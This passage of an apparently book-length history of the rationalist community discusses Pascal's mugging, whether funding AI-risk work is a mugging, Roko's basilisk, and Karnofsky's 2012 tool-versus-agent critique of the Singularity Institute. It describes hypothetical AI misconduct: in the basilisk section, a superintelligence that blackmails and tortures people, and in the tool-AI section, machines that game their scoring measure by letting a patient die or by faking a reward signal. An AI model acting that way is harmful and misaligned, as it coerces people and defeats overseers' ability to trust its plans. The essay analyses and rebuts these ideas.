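*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the problem into a dialogue between Pascal and the mugger. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet worth one happy day. Pascal puts the chance that the man has magic powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. He can find no flaw in the mathematics, and he cannot blame infinity because the offer is finite, so he hands over the wallet. Yudkowsky later objected that Bostrom's number, 10¹⁸, was too small to show the difficulty Yudkowsky had in mind, since he would happily give a stranger's claim to magic powers a probability lower than one in 10¹⁸. But a smaller probability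 would not have helped Bostrom's Pascal, because the mugger asks for the probability before deciding how much to promise and claims that he can deliver any finite amount.

### Ways to refuse, and what they cost

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas proved in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) that every way out of the problem has unwelcome consequences. They imagine a dying woman who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time, and she accepts. He then offers a ticket for a hundred years that is 99.9% as likely to work as the last, and so on. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, she holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

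A theory of value can rank the tickets in three ways. It can rank the final ticket above the first, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. It can rank one of the tickets no higher than the one before, however large the gain and however small the added risk, which they call timid. Or it can rank each ticket above the one before without ranking the last above the first, so a series of improvements need not add up to an improvement.

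The most familiar timid theory puts a ceiling on value. Suppose that saving *N* lives is worth

*N / (1 + N/B)*

where *B* is the ceiling, say a trillion lives. Small numbers count almost at face value, but however many lives the mugger names, they are worth less than a trillion. At a probability of 10⁻²⁰ his offer comes to less than a hundred-millionth of a life. Five dollars' worth of bednets, at Wilkinson's price, saves a four-hundredth of a life, which is 250,000 times as much.

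Under this formula, if astronomers discovered that nine trillion good lives had already been lived in other galaxies, the total would be near the ceiling, and saving a child here would be worth a hundredth of what it was worth the day before. Wilkinson similarly objects that a donor should not have to study how happy the ancient Egyptians were before choosing a charity. Beckstead and Thomas add a choice between two bets on a coin toss. One gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other raises the happy years to 10⁸⁰ but adds one second to the misery. If 10¹⁰ years is already close to the ceiling, the extra second outweighs all the extra years. Resisting a mugger who makes threats also requires a floor on how bad things can get, which Beckstead and Thomas find harder to believe in than a ceiling, since another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less because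 many came before it.

Under a second timid theory, we ignore very small probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714. The simple form fails because any outcome can be divided into finer ones. Ten happy years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any threshold, so the rule could have us ignore all of them even if the chance of ten happy years is one in two. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. But under the repaired rule, an option that would create 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than an option that would create one life with a probability just above it. Nobody has a good argument for putting the threshold in any particular place, and LessWrong's members were still asking where it should go in October 2025.

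Robin Hanson's reply changes the probabilities and leaves the values alone. In a world of *N* people, only a handful can ever hold the fate of all the others in their hands, so a person should start out thinking that the chance of being one of them is roughly 1 in *N*. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty. If *q* is the probability of the mugger's story before the penalty, then the expected number of lives at stake is

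*(q / N) × N = q*

and it no longer matters how many arrows he uses. Yudkowsky thought this the best answer he had heard, and he wanted to combine it with the penalty for complexity so that the sums would settle.

He also showed the penalty's drawbacks. Suppose the stranger tears open the sky and displays his control panel. A passer-by who gave his story a prior of one in a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) would need about 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence to believe it, far more than anyone's senses can take in. She would have to keep denying that he could save those people, whatever she saw. In Yudkowsky's second example, a colleague at a physics institute finds simple equations that fit every observation of dark energy but also imply that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants. A physicist who applies the penalty has to reject the equations because they would make people alive today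 far too important.

The penalty works better if the passer-by acts on the evidence without believing the story. Seeing the sky open might be a billion times more probable if the stranger is honest. With a prior of 1/*N*, the expected gain from paying then rises from one life to a billion, whatever *N* is, so she hands over the money though she is practically certain he is lying. Yudkowsky said this made him nervous. He would rather conclude that his prior had been wrong and start listening, but only if the sky actually opened, not because somebody asked him to imagine it. He conceded that this was not logically coherent, but defended it by arguing that no finite mind can know everything its beliefs imply. "There must be some kind of required condition for taking a hypothesis seriously", he wrote, but he did not say what it was, and he described the whole problem as wide open.

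An Effective Altruism Forum post, *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, argues that the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger is to be nearly certain that he is lying or mistaken. Its author accepts that this would still permit some long-shot gambles and that strong evidence could bring the problem back.

Wilkinson would accept the long shots. He argues that people's intuitions about small probabilities are too poor to settle the matter. In one experiment he cites, subjects would not pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. His *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends his argument about ancient Egypt against other philosophers' attacks. According to a forum summary, Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* also argues against a general refusal of long shots, because it conflicts with some very plausible principles, including the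 principle that for any possible outcome there is a better one.

Recklessness has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person will prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good. They imagine descendants who must choose between building a utopia and researching ways to attain infinite value, which they are nearly certain is unattainable. If reckless, they would probably put almost everything into the research, even as they became ever more certain that it would fail.

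Their last argument applies to people who try to give every idea some weight. Suppose someone is 99% sure that value has a ceiling and 1% sure that it has none. If she combines the two theories by weighting each by its probability, the second determines her choice whenever enough value is at stake, because 1% of an unlimited quantity is still unlimited. She ends up reckless despite believing that recklessness is almost certainly wrong. Beckstead and Thomas allow that one could take this as an objection to combining theories this way.

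Yudkowsky was therefore entitled to reject the mugger's argument without knowing what was wrong with it. He had no principle that justified rejecting it without unacceptable implications, and sixteen years later professional philosophers had mostly just made those implications more precise. But he had not always accepted the same response from others. An outsider who thought the argument about AI must be wrong somewhere, but could not say where, was reacting as he had to the mugger. In 2010 he blamed such reactions to cryonics and the intelligence explosion on the world being mad.

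### Whether AI risk is itself a mugging

Critics soon compared the Singularity Institute to the mugger. It also asked for a modest sum and spoke of an enormous number of lives, and its story sounded like science fiction. One critic on LessWrong wrote that any reasonable person who heard that a donated dollar saves eight lives would put the claim in the same category as Pascal's mugging.

Bostrom gave this charge some support. In 2013 he suggested that humanity might survive on Earth for another billion years, with room for at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as directly saving a million people. His numbers are less extreme than the mugger's, but his conclusion also depends mostly on multiplying a tiny probability by a huge payoff.

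Yudkowsky thought the critics had misunderstood his example, and he came to regret inventing the term. In *Pascal's Muggle* he wrote that Pascal's wager goes wrong because its probability is low, and that high stakes do not make a probability low. He believed that the danger from AI was substantial and that people had at least a middling chance of reducing it. Elsewhere he told people who work on extinction risk never to argue from tiny probabilities. He said that they have better options, and that anyone content with an arbitrarily small probability has stopped paying attention to what the world is like. By this rule, his own attitude in 1998 was wrong, because the probability of extinction had made almost no difference to his dedication. The rule is the closest he came to a principle for when to stop following an argument.

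The reply is correct but incomplete, because the value of a donation depends on how much it changes the probability of catastrophe, *p × r* in the notation used earlier. For a single donor, that change is always very small. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Pascal's mugging* compares this to voting. Suppose a vote has one chance in ten million of deciding an election, and the better result would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people. The vote is then worth $3,000 in expectation, and few people would call voting for that reason a Pascal's mugging.

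A useful test is to add up everyone's contributions. Ten million votes decide elections, but ten million payments to the mugger don't change the chance that he is honest. For AI risk, we can count only the seven billion people alive when Bostrom wrote. A $2,000 gift then saves as many lives in expectation as the same amount spent on Wilkinson's bednets if it lowers the probability of extinction by one in seven billion. A million such gifts, $2 billion in all, would have to lower it by about 0.014 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could reasonably believe that, but someone who puts it at one in a trillion could not, because the total risk would be smaller than the required cut.

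So the reply works only if the probability of catastrophe is not tiny, which critics such as Aaronson would not have accepted for the near future. The work as a whole must also make a real difference, and a beneficial one. Votes have a known effect on elections, and political scientists can estimate the chance of a tie from past results. Nobody had comparable evidence about the institute. It had spent its first years trying to speed up the technology it later feared, so it was unclear even whether its influence was helpful or harmful. GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky built his criticism around this weakness, and in 2011 he published a formula for discounting estimates that rest on little evidence.

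Yudkowsky tried to answer the worry that people who think they are saving the world are usually deluded. He supposed that the future could hold about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have ever lived were in a position to decide its fate. Under Hanson's penalty, the prior probability of being one of those humans is around 10⁻⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome that prior, and a person gets more than that by looking around the room. He argued that being one of perhaps 10,000 people who contribute to the project that saves the galaxies is a minor further coincidence compared with being an early human at all.

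Looking around the room shows people that they are humans on Earth, and clicking on a donation page shows them that they have donated to a charity concerned with extinction. But the donation doesn't show that the charity's work will save anyone, which is what the critics doubted. Yudkowsky complained that people who place themselves in a large class of cranks can never reason their way out, because they can dismiss each new argument as more self-deception. They can still show that they don't belong there by producing results that outsiders can check, but an institute without a working system was badly placed to do so.

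### Roko's basilisk

The second argument began in July 2010, when a LessWrong member called Roko posted a piece that combined two of Yudkowsky's ideas. One was "coherent extrapolated volition", his proposed goal for a Friendly AI, which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had made more moral progress. The other was his decision theory. According to LessWrong's reference entry *Roko's basilisk*, Roko was trying to use the decision theory to argue against the proposed goal.

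Most decision theories tell an agent to consider only what its choice will cause. Yudkowsky's also tells it to consider other agents whose choices are logically connected to its own. Take two identical programs that must each either cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. An agent that considers only causes defects. An agent that knows the other program is running the same calculation realises that whatever it picks, the other will pick too, and it cooperates. Neither program affects the other. Roko stretched this kind of connection across time:

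1. A benevolent superintelligence would want to have existed sooner, because people die every day that it isn't there to help them.
2. People alive now affect how soon it arrives, by giving or withholding money and work.
3. If some of them predict that it will punish everyone who knew about it and did not help, they have a reason to help.
4. The machine therefore has a reason to be the kind of agent that really does punish them. If they have died by then, it can punish a simulated copy.
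5. Someone who has never thought of this cannot respond to the threat, so punishing that person would achieve nothing. Reading the argument removes the protection.

The basilisk got its name from the last step. A commenter compared the post to a story by the science fiction writer David Langford about images that kill whoever sees them. The images are called basilisks, after the mythical creature with the deadly stare.

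The argument fails at the fourth step. An older version of *Roko's basilisk* on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, reports that most LessWrong commenters rejected the argument because nothing the machine does once it exists can make its existence more probable, so torturing people over their past decisions would waste resources. Roko's defenders could answer that Yudkowsky's decision theory was designed for agents that keep such commitments anyway. But an agent can keep its commitments without giving in to blackmail. A blackmailer gains only from victims who would yield, so it has no reason to threaten people who never would. The newer text of *Roko's basilisk* adds that the threat would need a great deal of shared information and trust between the two sides. The identical programs meet this condition because each can know exactly what the other is calculating. A person in 2010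 could not predict one particular future machine's reasoning in nearly that much detail.

Another objection to Pascal's wager also applies to Roko's basilisk. Someone who can imagine a machine that punishes people for not helping to build it can just as easily imagine one that punishes them for rushing. Yudkowsky's own warnings implied that haste was more likely to produce a machine with bad goals than one with good goals.

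Yudkowsky had a better principle for rejecting the basilisk than for rejecting the mugger. In his reply, which IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* reproduces, he told Roko in capital letters not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, since only that could give them a motive to carry out the threat. This follows from the decision theory. If a threat works only on people who have reasoned it through and would yield, declining to engage with it is a defence. But he was also telling Roko not to follow an argument, although his own admirers prized him for following arguments.

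The rest of the reply was mostly angry. He called Roko an idiot and wrote, "You have to be really clever to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought", as quoted in The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*. He was disheartened that people clever enough to do so could not keep quiet about it. He then deleted the post and banned the subject. The ban lasted five years, according to Wikipedia's article *Roko's basilisk*.

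*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post, quotes a 2014 Reddit comment in which Yudkowsky said he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko. He said he had been caught by surprise and was indignant to the point of shock, because Roko appeared to believe he had found an idea that could get its readers tortured and had published it anyway. Yudkowsky said he had never thought the argument correct, but had worried that it was close to other ideas that might be harmful and could not benefit anyone. His account deserves some caution because he gave it four years later, when the press was making fun of his site. But it fits what he wrote at the time, when he called the post stupid and also treated the subject as one to keep quiet about.

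### The distress and the legend

The evidence that the basilisk frightened anyone is thin. IFLScience quotes a statement that one person at the Singularity Institute, who wished to remain anonymous, was so worried by the idea that they had "terrible nightmares". It attributes the statement to Yudkowsky, but the words are probably Roko's, which Yudkowsky quoted before replying. Either way, it is a second-hand report about one person. The reader of Newsome's essay who wrote a few weeks later of members driven "nuts" may have had the basilisk in mind, but did not say which ideas were responsible.

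*A few misconceptions* blames the ban for much of the popular story that LessWrong's members believed in the basilisk and lived in fear of it. Outsiders took the deletion as proof of panic, and members who thought the argument was silly could not say so on their own site. Slate brought the story to a general audience in July 2014, and a headline in The Conversation later credited the basilisk with bringing a celebrity couple together. A more recent blog post, *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, attacks Yudkowsky's latest book partly by presenting the basilisk as a belief that comes from his website, although someone else posted it there and he took it down.

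*Roko's basilisk*, an article on a wiki run by the community's critics, is more careful. It grants that LessWrong's main contributors disclaim the basilisk, but says they still hold the transhumanist beliefs on which Roko built it. That is largely true. Many of them expected superintelligence and thought that a perfect copy of a person would be that person. But a person can accept most of an argument's premises and still reject its conclusion if one step is bad, and the members could say which step was bad.

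None of these accounts names anyone who gave money or changed jobs because of the threat, although some later groups based their conduct on related decision theory. The best-documented harm from the basilisk itself was to LessWrong's reputation, and Yudkowsky caused much of it by trying to suppress the idea.

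## GiveWell's 2012 review of the Singularity Institute and its author's change of mind

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. In 2016 an organisation he ran gave the institute half a million dollars.

Karnofsky had never dismissed AI risk. Writing for GiveWell (2010), he had granted that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and regretted that so many people refused to discuss them. In 2011 he interviewed the institute's staff and argued at length with one of its supporters, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He also read most of Yudkowsky's essays. For a long time he assumed that his doubts came from his own poor understanding, and he decided they were sound only after many of these conversations. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* sets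 out his doubts in detail.

In the notation used earlier, he doubted *r*, the share of the danger that the institute's work would remove. He thought the work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect would make a catastrophe more probable. He had little objection to *L*, the size of the loss, or *p*, its probability. He wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong if the only objections had concerned how soon advanced AI would come and how powerful it would be.

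### Tools and agents

The institute wanted to get a machine's goals right before anyone ran it. Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the institute had written a formal argument that its machine was Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% once somebody switched the machine on. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when people cannot test and correct them, and this plan allowed no testing. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers prove a system secure and then discover that the proof was wrong or proved the wrong thing.

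In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know that such careful people would fail. He argued that human wishes are complicated but not infinitely so, and said he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to work on the problem and faced no penalty for a wrong guess. His question was fair, since Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his 90%. But Yudkowsky's reassurance applied only if a wrong guess carried no penalty, and that penalty was what worried Karnofsky.

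As an alternative, Karnofsky proposed building advanced AI as a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another, and the software has no aim of its own that would give it a reason to trick the driver. In his account, a tool and an agent differ in a single step. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given their data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and leaves the decision to a person. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from what follows it, so he expected they could build very capable AI as a tool. They could then use it to study how to make a safe agent, experimenting as they went. It bothered him that the institute had published practically nothing about this option.

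Yudkowsky granted that a tool might turn out to be the best design, and that a tool which never rewrote itself would remove one part of the problem, but he thought most of the problem would remain. A machine that recommends plans needs some measure of a good plan, and he borrowed a reader's example of how that measure can go wrong. In the example, the machine scores its answers by how accurate they prove to be. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine reports, with 99.999% reliability, that the patient will soon die. The patient gives up and dies, so the prediction is accurate and the disease is gone at no cost. People may also be unable to check the machine's advice. If it recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will supposedly cure cancer, they may have to trust its prediction of how the protein will fold.

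Yudkowsky also thought it unfair to blame the institute for ignoring tools, because hardly anyone else who had thought about the problem had proposed them. Kurzweil wanted people to merge with machines, and others favoured different solutions. Most software also acts without human approval. Cars adjust their fuel mix automatically, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, believed that Karnofsky was wrong about tools but agreed that the institute had never explained why in clear writing.

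The argument became more precise when Karnofsky suggested testing it on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal agent. He imagined a practical approximation of AIXI that would print its plan in readable form and answer questions about the plan's effects, but could not carry it out. People would adjust the program until its plans looked safe, and only then follow one. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI's goals refer only to the signals it receives. He said nobody knew how to write a goal about the outside world for a machine that forms its own picture of that world. If people asked a machine like AIXI to cure cancer, he argued, it would plan to receive whatever signal stood for a cure.

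Yudkowsky's answer shows that a tool needs well-chosen goals too. Karnofsky's safeguard could still help, because someone who reads the plan may notice that it works by faking the signal. How often people would notice depends on how well they can understand plans cleverer than their own, and neither man had evidence about that.

The AI systems that companies later built partly supported both men. The chatbots that became famous after 2022 could discuss almost any subject but mostly just answered questions, which is close to Karnofsky's tool. Programmers soon added the step of carrying out actions. In March 2023 a program called Auto-GPT put OpenAI's model GPT-4 in a loop: the model proposed an action, and the program carried it out and returned the result to the model. Auto-GPT often got stuck, but AI agents that work in a similar loop are now widely used, especially for writing software.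 Programmers can easily add this step even if a system was first built without it. A systems administrator had described the same progression in a comment on the review, saying that he would write a program that answered a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible.

Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He argued that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of Friendliness, so the world would need security measures instead. He did not discuss companies selling agents as ordinary products to customers who would rather not approve every step. His own proposal ended with more automation, but only after the machine's plans had proved reliably safe. Muehlhauser was closer to the truth about whether advanced AI would remain a tool, since he had warned that agents would be too useful for everyone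 to avoid building them. But Karnofsky was closer on how people would learn to make AI safe, because researchers now do so largely by experimenting on working systems.

### Whether the institute was up to the job

Karnofsky also thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Muehlhauser replied that the institute wanted to assemble experts who would study whatever the problem turned out to require, and was not relying on one prediction of the future. Karnofsky answered that this made the donor's decision harder. Donors can judge an organisation with a narrow task on the particular results it promises, he argued, but one with a broad mission has to persuade them that its people are exceptionally able.

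He did not think they had shown this. Muehlhauser, who had been in charge for only six months when the review appeared, accepted much of the criticism.

| Karnofsky's complaint | Muehlhauser's answer | Conceded? |
|---|---|---|
| The institute argued its case poorly | Its arguments were often vague, and he was writing clearer ones | Largely |
| Few impressive people endorsed it | It had not tried very hard to get endorsements | Largely |
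| It avoided tests of its own ability | Tests were desirable, but commercial products would distract from the mission | Partly |
| Its staff believed, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational | They probably were more rational than most people, but had often overestimated it | Partly |
| Its activities did not match its goals | It needed money and supporters before it could assemble a research team | No |
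| Someone stole $118,803 from it in 2009 | Several people now checked the accounts regularly | Yes |

The theft came to 22% of the institute's budget for the year. The institute's activities also clearly didn't match its goals. When Karnofsky (2011) asked what everyone was doing, the staff told him that Michael Vassar, the president, was planning a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as diet and nutrition.

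The complaint about endorsements was a little harsh. Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011) had discussed one from Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google and had told other developers that they should listen to Yudkowsky. But Karnofsky wanted well-known supporters to endorse the institute's specific claims in public. He had heard its two most famous supporters, Thiel and Kurzweil, speak at its conferences and suspected that they disagreed with the institute.

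His criticism of the institute's confidence applies most directly to the habit of taking ideas seriously. He enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and disagreed with very little in them. But he thought they were no better evidence that Yudkowsky was rational than good essays on basketball would be that their author played well. He looked for achievements that would show rationality, such as successful companies, prizes or clear innovations, and found few. He also feared that people who think they are unusually rational will blame their critics' reasoning when they fail to persuade them, instead of re-examining their own. Yudkowsky had blamed others' reasoning two years earlier, when he concluded that the world was mad.

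Muehlhauser's comment under the review was more damaging than anything Karnofsky had written. Muehlhauser said that before September 2011 the institute had no strategic plan and no list of the research problems it was working on, and hardly tracked what its main projects cost. When he became an intern that April, he felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate. Yudkowsky objected that the improvements would have been impossible without more money than the institute had then. Muehlhauser replied that most of them were cheap and came straight out of a *For Dummies* guide to running a non-profit. He seems to have blamed "a gap in general rationality" instead. Yudkowsky later explained that he had known he could not run the organisation himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either.

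The people at the institute had reorganised their lives around a long argument about superintelligence, but for about a decade they did not follow standard bookkeeping advice. One reader asked whether they might also be missing basic points when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Another, who had watched the Wikimedia Foundation and other charities develop, said that volunteers commonly take years to learn such things. If so, the institute was run about as badly as other young charities, but a group offering to teach others to think should have done better.

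### Discounting a shaky estimate

Karnofsky also rejected the argument that, even if all these complaints were right, a tiny chance of saving humanity justified a gamble. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging and pointed out that Yudkowsky and Vassar rejected it too. He had given his reasons a year earlier in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011).

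Karnofsky began with online reviews. The website BeerAdvocate treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three perfect reviews therefore scores only 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. He wanted donors to treat estimates of a charity's value the same way, starting from what charitable projects usually achieve and moving away from it only as far as the quality of the estimate allows.

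Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. Suppose that the value of possible actions follows a bell curve around an average of zero, and that the errors in an estimate follow a bell curve too. The best guess after seeing the estimate is then

*estimate × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)*

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The prior variance describes how much actions really differ in value, and the error variance describes how far the estimate is likely to be wrong. Take a prior variance of 1. If someone estimates that an action is worth 1,000, but the standard deviation of the error is also 1,000, the error variance is a million and the adjusted value is

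*1,000 × 1 / (1 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.001*

An estimate of 1 with an error of 1 comes to 0.5, which is 500 times the adjusted value of the estimate of 1,000. When the error is as large as the claim, bigger claims are worth less. Donors who roughly discount estimates by hand get the opposite result. Someone who is 99.99% sure that the estimate of 1,000 is worthless still values the action at 0.1. If the claim rises to a billion and they remain just as sure, they value it at 100,000.

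The formula would handle the mugger if its assumptions held for him, but several are doubtful. The adjusted value falls as the claim rises only because the error rises just as fast. If the estimate rises to a million but the error stays at 1,000, the adjusted value rises to about 1.

The bell curve also matters. With a standard deviation of 1, it gives an action worth 10 or more a probability of less than one in 10²³, so it almost rules out extraordinary opportunities before anyone has looked for them. The philosopher Toby Ord objected in the comments that the mugger's case does not follow such a curve, and that the value of health programmes in poor countries doesn't quite follow one either, even on a logarithmic scale. Some of these programmes save nearly as much money as they cost, so their value per dollar spent has no clear upper limit. If very valuable actions are rare but not practically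 impossible, a large estimate should be discounted less.

Even for ordinary charities, people can disagree widely about the starting point. Another commenter, David Barry, took an estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for $100 and assumed this was among the best 5% of results for such charities. A typical one would then save a life for about $260 if the middle 95% of them differ in cost by a factor of ten, or about $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000. Karnofsky acknowledged that nobody could say exactly which group of past actions a donor should use for comparison.

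The formula also shrinks estimates of harm. It would give almost no weight to a poorly supported warning that some experiment could kill a million people, and the first warnings of a new danger are usually poorly supported. Karnofsky could reply that such a warning is a reason to investigate, and he complained that donors who take estimates literally have too little reason to investigate. But the formula does not determine how much investigation a warning deserves.

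He wrote that he trusted his intuitions more than the mathematics, and would probably go on objecting even if the mathematics turned out to be flawed. Yudkowsky had taken much the same attitude to the mugger.

### One chain of reasoning or many perspectives

Karnofsky developed those intuitions in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into a series of questions, makes a best guess at each and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In cluster thinking, a person looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects. They then weight each perspective by how well it would survive further study.

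He compared a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help people to colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar for each, then reduces each estimate to allow for doubts. In his example, the estimate for space research takes successive cuts of 95% because it is speculative, 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% because experts prefer vaccination and 95% because vaccination charities have a better record. This leaves one part in 8,000. The vaccination estimate is halved twice, which leaves a quarter. Space research still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as large, and estimates that count future generations easily reach that size.

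A cluster thinker counts the space calculation as one weak point in favour of space research, because so much of it is guesswork, and chooses vaccination because the other perspectives support it. A cluster thinker also gives a poor argument no extra weight for making a bigger claim, so a doubtful argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as fighting poverty counts no more than one that it is ten times as promising.

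Karnofsky thought cluster thinking led to better decisions. One missing or badly estimated step can ruin a long chain of reasoning, and correcting such mistakes more often leads a person back towards ordinary behaviour than away from it. Successful forecasters usually combine several models and don't let any of them dominate. If one component's estimate in a forecasting system differed from the rest by a factor of ten billion, the system's designers would suspect a bug.

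Karnofsky also thought the world was probably in greater need of sequence thinking than of cluster thinking. Sequence thinking makes assumptions visible, so others can challenge them, and it can produce surprising ideas that turn out to be extremely important. He observed that people who rely on it often ask naive questions about a new subject but eventually understand it more deeply, while cluster thinkers have sensible views from the start but improve less with study. He recommended using sequence thinking to explore and discuss ideas, and cluster thinking to decide what to do.

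On this view, taking ideas seriously is a good way to explore possibilities that other people miss. Yudkowsky went wrong in the 1990s when he also relied on a single chain of reasoning to decide what to do.

Cluster thinking has a weakness that matters for new dangers. Several perspectives are stronger evidence than one only if they can be wrong for different reasons. In 2012, expert opinion, common sense and the lack of famous supporters all counted against the institute. But if most AI researchers had never examined the question, all three mostly reflected how few people had looked at it. Karnofsky had asked in 2011 for lines of analysis "as unrelated to one another as possible", but it is hard to tell from outside whether lines of analysis are unrelated.

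### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky and the institute kept talking. Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records him asking the institute's leaders who was doing what. In the *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky about existential risk* (2014), he said he was interested in global catastrophes generally and did not want to sharply separate extinction from other catastrophes. By then he was building Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and advised the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, on their giving.

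In May 2016 he announced that AI risk would be one of its priorities. He estimated at least a 10% chance that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution would arrive within twenty years. That September he said he had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk, the promise of the effective altruism movement, and how much weight to give measurable results and feedback. He had judged the Singularity Institute harshly on the last of these in 2012.

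Karnofsky (2016) also recalled that most of the institute's supporters he had met relied on the argument that even an infinitesimal chance of success was enough to justify supporting it. For some time, he therefore thought his main disagreement with them was about Pascal's mugging. But he did not need to accept that argument once he put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10%.

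His opinion of the institute improved less. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI, as it was now called, $500,000. It said it had strong reservations about the quality of MIRI's research and its relevance to AI risk, but it valued MIRI's early role in drawing attention to the problem. In 2017 it gave another $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had praised MIRI's work on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. In 2020 it gave about $7.7 million more.

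Argument alone probably did not change Karnofsky's mind, since the institute had answered his main objections by July 2012 and he remained unconvinced. The evidence changed much more between 2012 and 2016. Five months after his review, a neural network (a program that learns from examples) won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In January 2015 many leading AI researchers signed an open letter calling for work on keeping AI safe and beneficial, and in March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. Karnofsky had said in 2012 that impressive endorsements might change his view of the institute. The letter showed that respected experts thought the subject worth studying, though it did not endorse the institute's theories. His decision to fund work on AI risk while doubting MIRI's research fits this evidence well.

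He also became closer to people who worked on AI. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers who advised it, Amodei and Paul Christiano, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister. Friendship cannot fully explain his change of mind, because Amodei had already helped him with the 2011 formula and commented on a draft of the 2012 review. But Amodei had since moved into AI research, so some of the expert opinion that reached Karnofsky now came from his friends. By his own standard, which called for unrelated lines of analysis, he should have given their agreement less weight than the same agreement among strangers.

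## Epistemic learned helplessness: the case for ignoring good arguments

Karnofsky wanted donors to discount arguments that rest on little evidence. Scott Alexander, the pen name of an American psychiatrist who was among LessWrong's most popular writers, thought that most people should usually give such arguments no weight at all. He made his case in a 2013 essay, which he reposted in 2019. In fields where he cannot tell good arguments from bad ones, Alexander has stopped letting arguments change his mind. He called this policy "epistemic learned helplessness", after the psychological term for the state of an animal or person that has failed so often that it stops trying.

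Other members of LessWrong had been worrying since 2009 about what happens to people who do let arguments change their minds.

### Blind spots that protect people

Phil Goetz's *Reason as memetic immune disorder* starts from a book by A. J. Jacobs, who spent a year trying to obey every commandment in the Bible. Jacobs found many of them illegal, impossible or embarrassing, including a rule against eating fruit from a tree less than five years old. Yet this troubles very few of the Americans who call the Bible the word of God. Goetz argued that people who grow up in a religion learn from those around them which parts they may ignore. Converts have not learned this, so some do what scripture says. As a child, Goetz heard missionaries describe new converts who prayed for things and assumed that God would provide them.

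Learning to reason can affect people in the same way, Goetz argued, by removing the blind spots that kept a belief harmless. He suggested this was how some educated Muslims became terrorists: they picked up the idea at Western universities that beliefs should be consistent, then applied it to the Koran. He cited a study of 75 terrorists, which found that more than half had attended a Western college and only 9% a madrassa, or religious school. The figures fit his theory, but they would also fit if people planning attacks in Western countries simply preferred recruits who could get a visa and speak the language.

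Goetz offered few remedies. He suggested being careful about disagreeing with everyone around you, though he thought most people are already too careful about this. He also suggested treating disgust at a conclusion as a warning. Disgust would not have stopped Yudkowsky in 1998, when he wrote that the death of humanity might not be so horrible.

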